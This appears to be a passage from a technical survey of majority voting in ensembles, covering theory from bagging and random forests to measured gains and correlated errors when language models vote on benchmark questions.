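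*Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) was an early comparison of boosting and bagging on a collection of standard datasets. With rules that test a single feature, boosting cut the error rate by about 55% on average, compared with 11% at best for bagging. With full decision trees, which are much less stable, the figures were about 25% and 20%. Boosting thus had far more to correct in the single-feature rules, while bagging nearly matched it with trees.

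### Why three fully trained classifiers can be enough

A separate line of theory explains why voting also helps classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. It assumes the realizable setting, in which some rule in a known class labels every example correctly. A consistent classifier is a rule from that class that labels all its training examples correctly.

The relevant measure of the class's size is its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Stumps on a line have d = 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points −, +, − from left to right.

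For a class of VC dimension d, a classifier that fits all n training examples can have an expected error as high as a constant times (d/n) × ln(n/d). The best possible algorithm reaches a constant times d/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the extra factor ln(n/d) is about 7. Steve Hanneke found the first algorithm that avoids this factor. It takes a majority vote of classifiers trained on about n^0.79 carefully overlapping subsets of the data.

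*Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proves that ordinary bagging does as well as Hanneke's algorithm, up to a constant factor. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for such guarantees. Bagging also needs fewer members. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, Larsen's theorem needs about 230 resamples, while Hanneke's algorithm uses about 1,500 subsets. Larsen also shows that running a version of AdaBoost on each resample and taking a vote of the results makes the best possible use of the data when starting from a weak learner.

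In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) study an even simpler method that splits the training examples into three equal parts, trains one consistent classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. They prove that its expected error is at most a constant times d/n, which a single consistent classifier cannot guarantee.

The vote fails only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. Let p_x be the probability that a classifier trained on a fresh part of the data is wrong on example x. Its expected error is the average of p_x, but because the parts don't overlap, two classifiers are both wrong on x with probability p_x². If p_x is 5% on a fifth of the examples and zero elsewhere, each classifier has an error rate of 1%, but a given pair is wrong together on only 0.05% of the examples. The vote can still fail often on examples where p_x is large, but these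 must be rare, because otherwise the training data would contain many of them and a consistent classifier would get them right.

The three parts must not overlap for this guarantee to hold. Hans Simon had proposed training the three classifiers on one third, two thirds and all of the data, which gives two of them more examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this version is worse than the best possible rate by a factor that grows very slowly, like the logarithm of a logarithm.

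Their own high-probability guarantee for the vote of three also had a small extra factor, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved them right. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's error rate is at most

10⁷ × [d + ln(1/δ)]/n

The constant is far too large for practical use. With d = 10 and 95% confidence, the error bound stays above 100% until there are about 130 million training examples. The bound establishes how fast the worst-case error falls with more data, but on a particular dataset, one classifier trained on all of the examples may beat a vote of three classifiers that were each trained on a third of them.

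## What trained ensembles show: disagreement measured against error

A worst-case guarantee gives little information about how a vote will perform on a particular dataset. Someone with labelled examples can instead train a few classifiers, measure their accuracy and how much their errors overlap, and use those figures to predict how much a vote will gain.

### Strength and correlation in random forests

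A random forest is a bagged ensemble of decision trees with extra randomness. At each split, the training algorithm considers only a few randomly drawn inputs. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, limits the error rate of a very large forest using two quantities. The strength s is the average lead, in vote share, of the right label over the strongest wrong one. The correlation ρ measures how far the trees' leads rise and fall together. With two classes, s = 2p − 1 and ρ is the error correlation. The limit is

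error rate of a very large forest ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s²

With two classes, the right label's lead on an example is 1 − 2W, where W is the share of members that vote wrongly. The lead averages s, and the forest errs where it is negative. In a large ensemble, W has variance ρe(1 − e), where e is the member error rate, so the lead has variance 4ρe(1 − e) = ρ(1 − s²). By Chebyshev's inequality, if s is positive, the forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s².

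If ρ is 0.1 and the trees are 70% accurate, s is 0.4 and the limit is 0.1 × 0.84/0.16 = 52.5%. This is almost uninformative, because a coin toss errs only 50% of the time. If the trees are 90% accurate, s is 0.8 and the limit is 0.1 × 0.36/0.64 = 5.6%, a little over half of a single tree's error rate. The limit guarantees a gain over the average member only if ρ is below s²/(4p), where p is the members' accuracy. This threshold is 0.18 at an accuracy of 0.9, 0.057 at 0.7 and 0.017 at 0.6.

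Breiman says the bound is probably loose and uses the ratio ρ/s², correlation divided by squared strength, as a guide. Lower values are better. Changing a forest's settings often changes both correlation and strength. On sonar recordings, Breiman varied the number of inputs considered at each split from 1 to 50. Beyond about four inputs, strength stopped rising but correlation kept growing, and the forest's error rate slowly rose with it.

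The bound can fail to predict a very large gain. Breiman simulated a ten-class problem with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, each carrying very little information. The best possible classifier would misclassify 1.0% of the examples.

| Inputs considered per split | Average tree's error | Strength | Correlation | Limit from the bound | Forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | over 100% | 10.7% |
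| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 88% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 76% | 2.8% |

These trees are wrong more often than right, but the right label still gets more votes on average than any other, so a plurality vote of 2,000 or more trees is usually correct. Breiman could not get AdaBoost to run on the same data because the trees were too weak.

### Disagreement relative to error

Theisen and colleagues measure the gain from voting as a share of the error that was there to remove. Their ensemble improvement rate is

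EIR = (average member's error rate − vote's error rate)/average member's error rate

A vote that cuts the error rate from 20% to 12% has an EIR of 0.4. The measure is relative, so a drop from 2% to 1% has the same EIR as one from 40% to 20%. On 19 real and synthetic datasets, Breiman's forests had EIRs between 0.22 and 0.89. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of a forest. Each tree learned from a resample and a restricted choice of inputs, so a single tree trained on all the data and inputs would usually be more accurate than the average tree in the forest.

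The disagreement-error ratio (DER) is the rate at which two randomly drawn members give different labels, divided by the average member's error rate. With two classes it has a simple meaning. If q is the chance that a second member also gets wrong an example that the first got wrong, then

DER = 2(1 − q)

A second member therefore avoids most of the first one's mistakes when the DER is above 1 and repeats most of them when the DER is below 1.

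Theisen and colleagues prove that for any competent ensemble with K classes,

DER ≥ EIR ≥ [2(K − 1)/K] × DER − (3K − 4)/K

The lower limit on the EIR is DER − 1 with two classes and 1.8 × DER − 2.6 with ten. Competence already ensures that the EIR isn't negative, so the lower limit is useful only when it is above zero, which requires a DER above 1 with two classes, 1.25 with three and about 1.44 with ten. The required DER rises with the number of classes because, with more than two, two members can disagree when both are wrong.

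Suppose five members sort 100 photographs into two classes, with these invented results:

| Members that are wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 42 | 32 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The ensemble is competent. Its members cast 100 wrong votes out of 500, so the average error rate is 20%. The vote is wrong on 12 photographs, so the EIR is 0.4.

Five members form ten pairs. Four pairs disagree on each of the 36 photographs that one or four members get wrong, and six disagree on each of the 22 that two or three get wrong. This gives 36 × 4 + 22 × 6 = 276 disagreements in 1,000 comparisons, or 27.6%. The theorem's disagreement rate also includes cases where the same member is drawn twice, which happen one time in five and never produce a disagreement. That rate is therefore 0.8 × 27.6% = 22.1%, and the DER is 1.10. By the theorem, the EIR lies between 0.10 and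 1.10, so the vote's error rate is at most 17.9%.

The upper limit holds because the vote can improve on a member only where the two disagree. The winning label has the fewest dissenters, so a random member disagrees with the vote no more often than with another random member. The gain in accuracy therefore can't exceed the rate at which members disagree with each other. This argument doesn't assume competence.

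The lower limit does need it. With two classes:

1. Two randomly drawn members are both wrong on a share of the examples equal to the mean of W². This is also the average error rate minus half the disagreement rate, here 20% − 11.04% = 8.96%.
2. Competence pairs each lost example, with wrong-vote share W, with a won example whose share is at least 1 − W.
3. Since W² + (1 − W)² is never below one half, each such pair adds at least one half to the total of W². The share of lost examples is therefore at most twice the mean of W², or 17.9%.

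In a very large two-class ensemble of equally accurate members, the DER equals 2p(1 − ρ), so it depends on the same two quantities as Breiman's bound, member accuracy p and error correlation ρ. The table compares the two limits at ρ = 0.1.

| Member accuracy | Member's error | DER | Limit on vote's error from strength and correlation | Limit from DER, if competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 1.08 | over 100% | 36.8% |
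| 0.7 | 30% | 1.26 | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.44 | 17.8% | 11.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.62 | 5.6% | 3.8% |

The DER gives the tighter limit in every row but requires an extra condition. Breiman's limit becomes tighter when errors are almost independent. At a correlation of 0.01 and an accuracy of 0.9, Breiman's limit is 0.6% and the DER's is 2.2%.

With two classes, the theorem allows the EIR to vary over a range one unit wide for a given DER, so the DER alone can't determine the EIR. The earlier three arrangements of ten objects have identical pairwise counts, and therefore the same DER, but their EIRs are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. How well the DER predicts the gain in practice depends on the ensembles that people train.

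### Which ensembles gain from a vote

Theisen and colleagues tested six kinds of ensemble on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), film reviews (IMDB), chemical toxicity (QSAR), thyroid disease, and seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

| Ensemble | Members | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 100 | digits, toxicity, thyroid |
| Bagged linear classifiers on random features | 30 | digits, toxicity, thyroid |
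| ResNet18 image networks, trained from different random starts | 5 | photographs |
| Bayesian image networks | 100 | photographs |
| Bayesian text networks | 100 | film reviews |
| BERT language models, fine-tuned | 25 | GLUE tasks |

The sizes come from the main text. The appendix gives 20 trees for the forests. A Bayesian ensemble draws its networks from a probability distribution over the network's weights, given the training data.

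On held-out examples, the competence condition held in almost every case, including on artificially corrupted photographs. It failed slightly on two of the seven language tasks, and Theisen and colleagues think these failures may be noise from small test sets.

They then varied the size of the networks, the number of random features and the number of leaves per tree, and plotted the EIR against the DER. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on the thyroid data. These correlations are much stronger than the theorem requires. But the slope of the fitted line differed between forests and random-feature classifiers even on the same dataset, so a line fitted to one kind of ensemble does not give the gain for another.

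The size of the gain depended strongly on whether the members were interpolating, meaning they labeled every training example correctly. As Theisen and colleagues gave the random-feature classifiers more capacity, the DER and EIR rose until the classifiers could just fit their training data, then fell. The ResNet18 ensembles showed a similar, sometimes sharp, drop, and every one with a DER below 1 was interpolating. The fine-tuned BERT models, which are very large for their training sets, had a DER below 1 and a low EIR on all seven tasks. The Bayesian networks, which do not fit their training data perfectly, had a DER above 1 and a high EIR on both their datasets.

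Random forests are the exception because their trees stop growing once they fit their training examples perfectly. The DER and EIR then level off instead of falling, and forests keep their large gains. A perfect fit to the training data therefore suggests smaller gains from voting for neural networks, but not for random forests.

The upper limit is useful for deciding whether to train more networks after the first. Suppose the first network errs on 5% of the test examples, and a second training run produces one with the same error rate that disagrees with the first on 1.5% of them. The DER is then 1.5/5 = 0.3. If further networks have the same error and disagreement rates, even a very large vote will remove at most 30% of the error, leaving at least 3.5%.

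### Polarization and predicting a larger ensemble

Kim and colleagues replace the factor of two in the lower-limit argument with a measured quantity. They define an ensemble's polarization η as the share of examples on which more than half of the members are wrong, divided by the mean of W². With two classes and no ties,

vote's error rate = η × the rate at which two random members are both wrong

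Polarization can be as high as 4, but it is at most 2 for competent ensembles. In the photograph example it is 12/8.96 = 1.34.

Kim and colleagues conjecture that independently trained, interpolating neural networks have a polarization below 4/3. They measured it in image networks of several designs, varying the width and the training batch size. Polarization was nearly constant within a dataset, and all but one of the interpolating ensembles fell below 4/3. Their theorem limits polarization only to the larger of 4/3 and a second number calculated from the data, so it does not prove the conjecture. The second number is often above 4/3 for networks that fit poorly.

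If polarization is about 4/3, three trained members are enough to forecast the error rate of a larger ensemble. Let e be the members' average error rate and d the rate at which two different members disagree with exactly one of them right. The forecast for N members is

4/3 × [e − (N − 1)/N × d/2]

With e = 10% and d = 12%, the formula gives 6.9% for five members, 6.1% for ten and 5.3% for a very large ensemble. The factor (N − 1)/N is the probability that two random draws pick different members, which rises as the ensemble grows. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the first few members, and each doubling of the ensemble halves the improvement that remains.

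Kim and colleagues found that such forecasts were very close to real votes on five combinations of network and image dataset, with up to 20 members. The earlier bounds they tested, including the one based on the DER, were far above even the average member's error rate. They also tried replacing 4/3 with the polarization measured on the three members.

The forecast assumes that polarization stays about the same as members join, which need not be true. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs ensembles whose members all average 75% accuracy, but whose voting accuracy changes direction as they grow. The earlier mixtures of easy and hard examples did the same. In one such mixture, members are right 90% of the time on 70% of the examples and 40% of the time on the rest, with independent errors on each example.

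| Members | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote's accuracy | 75.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 70.0% |

Three such members form a competent ensemble with a polarization of 1.34. The formula forecasts an error rate of about 15% for a very large vote, but the true rate is 30%. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the forecast rarely fails this way for image networks, but it would fail on a dataset with a cluster of examples that most members narrowly get wrong. The safest check is to train a few more members and see whether their vote follows the predicted curve.

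### Tests since 2024

Researchers have tested the competence condition more than the formulas built on it. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) applies it to medical images, where catching disease matters more than overall accuracy. The paper looks only at patients who have the disease, for whom accuracy is the same as recall, and tests whether the ensemble is competent within each age, skin-type or racial group. If it is, voting can't lower recall for that group below the average of the ensemble's members.

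Their ensembles have 21 members that share one pretrained image network but learn from different parts of the data. The researchers adjust each member until every group's recall reaches a chosen minimum. On the two datasets with plotted results, no group was competent when this minimum was below one half, and violations became small above it. This matches the spam filter whose members each caught only 45% of the spam.

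When a group has few patients, its measured recall may overstate the true value. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore calculate how far above one half the measured recall should be. Their formula gives about 65% at 95% confidence, with 60 diseased patients for setting the minimum and another 60 for testing. On a dataset of skin conditions, they averaged the best accuracy achievable at each minimum recall from 50% upwards. Their ensembles scored 67.7%, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 51.3% for a single network. On a skin-cancer dataset, the gap between their ensembles and an ordinary one was much smaller, at 71.1% to 69.8%.

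These results support competence as a practical check, but they don't test how closely the EIR follows the DER. The 4/3 conjecture also appears to have been neither proved nor refuted since Kim and colleagues' work. According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), researchers have rarely turned the claim that complementary language models or human–AI teams do better into numerical predictions and tested them across different kinds of task. *Ensemble Performance Through the Lens of Linear Independence of Classifier Votes* (2025) describes the theory linking ensemble size to accuracy as still open. The near-linear relationship between the EIR and the DER is therefore well documented for the forests and modest-sized networks studied in 2023, and a reasonable guess elsewhere.

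### The best member and the missing labels

The EIR and the DER both use the average member's error rate, so a vote can have a high EIR and still be less accurate than its best member. In panels of language models that Tieman and Markou tested, the average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly and the plurality vote 78.1%. The EIR is 0.37, a substantial gain, but the best member answered 84.7% correctly.

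For three members, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* gives the exact gain over the best one as

1 − B − 3D + 2F

Here B is the best member's accuracy, D is the rate at which two members are both wrong, averaged over pairs, and F is the rate at which all three are wrong. With two classes, the average error rate and the disagreement rate determine D but not B or F. The average member is a fair baseline when the members come from repeated runs of one training procedure, since they differ little in accuracy, but a poor one for a mixed panel with one strong member.

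The other practical limit is that measuring the average error rate, and therefore the DER, requires labelled examples. Bagging can reduce the number needed, because the training examples that each tree's resample leaves out can replace a separate test set. Breiman uses them to estimate the forest's error, strength and correlation.

Measuring disagreement takes only two sets of predictions and no labels. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) describes a way to estimate a neural network's error rate from how often separately trained copies disagree on unlabelled data. This estimate can't replace labels in the DER, because using the disagreement rate as the error rate makes the ratio 1 for every ensemble. Theisen and colleagues measured ratios on both sides of 1, and someone deciding whether to train more members needs to know which side their ensemble falls on.

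## What votes among language models show

A vote among language models can combine many answers from one model or one answer from each of several models. Repeated answers from one model can differ because most models choose their words partly at random. These answers all come from the same model, so the members are equally accurate and there is no best member to compare the vote with. When the members are different models, the vote can be more accurate than the average model and still less accurate than the best one.

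### Many samples from one model

A model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and each sample is a separate draw. As in any large plurality vote of independent members, the most common answer wins, so the accuracy of a very large vote is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) builds this result on *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, 2024). The earlier paper treats a benchmark as a mixture of easy and hard questions to explain why accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

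Suppose a model faces three questions:

- On the first, it gives the right answer 80% of the time.
- On the second, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time.
- On the third, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time.

A single sample is right half the time on average. A very large vote gets the first two questions right and the third wrong. On the third question, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote of five samples 32%, and a vote of 21 about 17%. As in the earlier mixtures of easy and hard examples, if enough questions were like the third, a very large vote would be less accurate than a single sample.

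Fortuna and Bertalanič also limit how much a vote can gain or lose. With two possible answers, if a sample is right with probability p, a very large vote changes the accuracy on that question by 1 − p when p is above one half and by −p when it is below. The size of the change is never more than 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that exactly one of two samples is right. Averaged over all questions,

largest possible gain or loss = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

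where p̄ is the model's average accuracy and ρ is the error correlation between two samples. A model with an accuracy of 34% and a correlation of 0.78 could gain or lose at most ten points.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the actual gains for 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using up to 30 samples per question. The models were SmolLM3 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Marin 8B, Phi-4 14B, gpt-oss-20b, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The table gives averages over all 13.

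| Benchmark | One sample | Change in the vote's accuracy from 2 to 30 samples | At least one of 30 samples right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | +0.3 points | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | +1.0 | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | +1.3 | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | +0.8 | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.1% | +0.8 | 88.4% |

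The right answer often appears among the 30 samples, but on many of those questions a wrong answer appears more often. The average correlation between samples was 0.78, and the predicted accuracy of a very large vote was only 0.4 to 1.2 points above that of one sample. Calculations that treated the samples as independent draws matched the measured votes to within half a point on average.

These low accuracies and small gains partly reflect the prompts, which asked for the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Two models, gpt-oss-20b and the distilled Qwen model, reasoned before answering anyway. Their samples were less correlated (0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others), and going from one sample to 30 raised accuracy by 7.2 points for one and 2.8 for the other. The other models' accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. A plausible reason is that separate chains of reasoning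 go wrong in different places, so their wrong answers differ while the correct chains arrive at the same answer.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, from 0.2 to 1.0 made samples from Qwen2.5 7B less correlated and made it more likely that at least one was right. The vote's accuracy didn't change, because the extra variety came from more kinds of wrong answer. When an answer is a single word or symbol, a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but keeps them in the same order, so the most likely answer stays the same.

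Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the samples read each other's answers and revise their own. With five samples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9% after two rounds of revision. The gain was 26.5 points when each sample read one other and 26.6 when it read 29, so the number of voters hardly mattered. Much of the gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, since a single sample given five times as much text to work with gained 12.4 points without any exchange of answers.

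### Nine judges from seven families

The most common answer to a question can differ between models, so a panel could in principle correct mistakes that repeatedly sampling one model cannot. Kohli tested this in May 2026 with nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. People increasingly use such panels to grade the output of other models.

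The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. On 1,000 pairs from the MNLI collection, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8% and averaged 67.5%. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time.

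To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label when each label was correct, separately for pairs on which people agreed a lot, somewhat or little. Kohli then simulated a panel by drawing each judge's vote independently from these frequencies, and the panel was right about 94% of the time. A direct calculation gives nearly the same figure for nine independent judges with an accuracy of 67.5%, if their mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels.

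The real judges tended to err on the same pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of these, all nine chose the same wrong label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were equivalent to about 1.96.

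The results were similar on three other datasets: SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs; AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better; and RewardBench, where it is to choose the better of two responses to a request.

| Dataset | Classes | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
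| SNLI | 3 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge clearly beat the panel on three datasets and roughly tied it on MNLI, where the panel led by two pairs in 1,000. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items that supplied its score, which slightly inflates that score, but by far too little to explain the judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

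Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less alike. The correlation between two judges' errors was only about 0.05 higher within a family than across families, and the three most similar pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were close to those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

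Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Reasoning therefore made the judges' errors more alike, whereas in the tests by Fortuna and Bertalanič the two models that reasoned first produced less similar samples. The task may explain the difference, since a slip in arithmetic can lead to many wrong numbers, while a doubtful reading of a sentence leads to one of two wrong labels.

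Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only to 72.2%. This is a weak test of weighting, because the judges are so similar in accuracy that any four outweigh any other three. The weights could change the result only on the 11 pairs where labels tied. Across all four datasets, no method with stable results closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

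### How much of this is due to the reference labels

Some of these pairs have no clear answer. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A man is performing for an audience". Many people would say the second follows from the first, but strictly the first does not mention an audience. If 55 of 100 people choose one label and 45 choose the other, nine judges who all choose the minority label are counted as making the same mistake. Kohli took a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most, and acknowledges that for these pairs the majority label may be a preference rather than a correct answer.

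The replications rebut most of this objection. On the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number of votes was 2.67, only slightly above the 2.18 for the whole set. RewardBench, which has fixed labels, had the lowest effective number, 1.99, and the best single judge there still beat the panel by 2.8 points.

Kohli also compared the models with people. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because their majority defines the correct label.

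Contestable labels matter more for the size of the shortfall. Some of the 22-point gap on MNLI probably comes from answers that a reasonable person would accept. The gap on RewardBench is 6.8 points. The simulation also separates pairs only by how much people disagreed, which may not be what makes a pair hard for a model. Using ten levels of disagreement instead of three roughly doubled the share of the MNLI gap that difficulty explains, from 6.8% to 13.5%. Finer measures of difficulty might explain more, but they would not make the panel more accurate.

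### When models prefer the same answer

Language models can agree so often that their majority vote is about as accurate as a single model. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily calls to buy or sell 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. A call counted as correct if the price moved in the predicted direction over about a month. On the 177 occasions when all three made a call and the outcome was known, the models were right 60.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time. The majority vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

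The error correlation was 0.96, because at least 95% of these joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy. The members were therefore almost always right or wrong together, and the vote was close to a constant guess of "buy," whose accuracy depends on how often stocks rise. The month-long periods overlap and most of the stocks are technology companies, so the 177 calls provide much less evidence than 177 independent tests would. This makes the exact accuracies uncertain, but not the near-unanimity.

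Multiple-choice questions leave more room for disagreement, but models still tend to choose the same wrong option. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The accuracies were:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 86.9%, GPT-5.4 85.9% and GLM 5.2 85.6%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 80.3%, GLM 4.6 79.0%, Kimi K2.5 75.4%, DeepSeek V3.2 72.8%, WizardLM-2 72.1% and Qwen3 235B 70.8%
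- Nemotron 49B 69.5%, Qwen2.5 72B 67.2%, Llama 3.3 70B 66.2%, Nova Lite 58.4% and Command R 57.7%

The vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, almost ten points better than the average model (74.6%) but worse than each of the top four. The weaker models outvote the stronger ones, but unequal accuracy alone doesn't explain the result, because a vote of 15 independent models with these accuracies would be right on nearly every question.

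When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, two wrong models would have agreed a third of the time. Questions that only one or two models missed may have raised the 87% figure, since agreement is always 100% when only one model is wrong. Even so, when many models choose the same wrong option, a large panel can get questions wrong that its best members answer correctly.

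At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the models collectively "know" the answer and that voting fails to recover it. But if 15 models each chose at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A high figure like this on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence of what the models know.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

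The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. A vote returns one of its members' answers, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus this rate. The same limit applies to a router, which sends each question to the model predicted to do best. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the rate in June 2026 on a pool of 67 models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek V4, with smaller pools for some tasks.

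| Task | Models | Questions | Best model | All models wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Programming problems | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

The first two rates are imprecise because they are based on 17 and 5 questions. The 95% intervals are 3.0% to 8.1% for mathematics and 2.6% to 17.6% for programming.

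The zero for graduate science comes mostly from the multiple-choice format. Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the answer options and used a panel of five language models to grade the replies. Every model failed on ten of the 79 questions (12.7%), whereas at least one model had answered each of them correctly in multiple-choice form. A model that doesn't know the answer can still guess the right option, and with dozens of models at least one nearly always does. A vote rarely benefits from such guesses, because the lucky model is usually outnumbered.

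The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong, for the same reason that pairwise counts did not determine the accuracy of three classifiers. Chen took the model that gave the ceiling on a very large vote, in which each member's score has a shared and an individual part, and fitted it to the MATH-500 results. It predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 2.1% of the questions, but they failed together on 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for two models and fell further short as the pool grew. Chen's explanation is that some questions are too hard for every model, which a smooth distribution of difficulty does not capture.

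A question that every model misses may not be evidence of a shared weakness, since an error in the reference answer can also make every model count as wrong. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed the same five questions. Three of these were one about a document that the models did not receive, one that Manrique and colleagues call ambiguous, and one on which legal doctrine is contested.

In practice, votes usually stay well below this limit. On MATH-500, the best model is 11 points below the highest possible accuracy, but a vote improves on that model only if it corrects more of the model's errors than it introduces. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the majority vote was ten points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and two points less accurate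 on an easier mixture.

### Where voting helped

The result changes when members are closer in accuracy. Chen took six models whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5% and compared votes among them to votes among repeated samples of the best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples of the best model. With three votes on each side, the mixed group was ahead by 2.7 points on average and led in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

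The system for identifying speakers at city council meetings, in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, reached a similar result with one model. All three of its members are Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each receives different information about a speaker:

- The first hears a recording of the speaker and five labelled examples from a fixed collection.
- The second hears people who spoke at about the same time in the same meeting, with labels that the system predicted in an earlier pass.
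- The third hears three consecutive speakers and labels the middle one.

The vote's accuracy is 87.7%, against 84.7% to 86.7% for its three members alone. Between 24% and 30% of each member's errors are unique to that member. Repeated samples of one model all receive the same input, whereas here a clue missing from one recording may be present in another.

The vote beats its best member by only one point, about 18 of the 1,761 speakers, and that lead could be chance (p = 0.097). Its lead over each of the other two is much too large to be chance. A vote among independent members with the same accuracies would reach 94.3%.

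Kamen and Kamen (2025), in *Majority Rules*, report a far larger gain from combining ten models: Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, Llama 3 8B and 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral, and the two sizes of GPT OSS. The models assigned 8,660 texts to categories from a list of 698 used in online advertising. The best single model had an F1 score of 0.55. Two models together reached 0.73, five 0.82 and all ten 0.92.

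Each model may assign several categories to a text, and the ensemble keeps every category whose agreement score passes a cut-off. Individually, the models found 60% to 87% of the categories that human experts had chosen, but more than half of the categories they returned were wrong. An expert's category therefore typically gets support from most of the models, while only one or two may choose the same wrong category out of nearly 700 possible ones. A cut-off removes the wrong categories and keeps most of the right ones, much as the lower cut-off in the spam example separated messages that many members flagged from those that few did.

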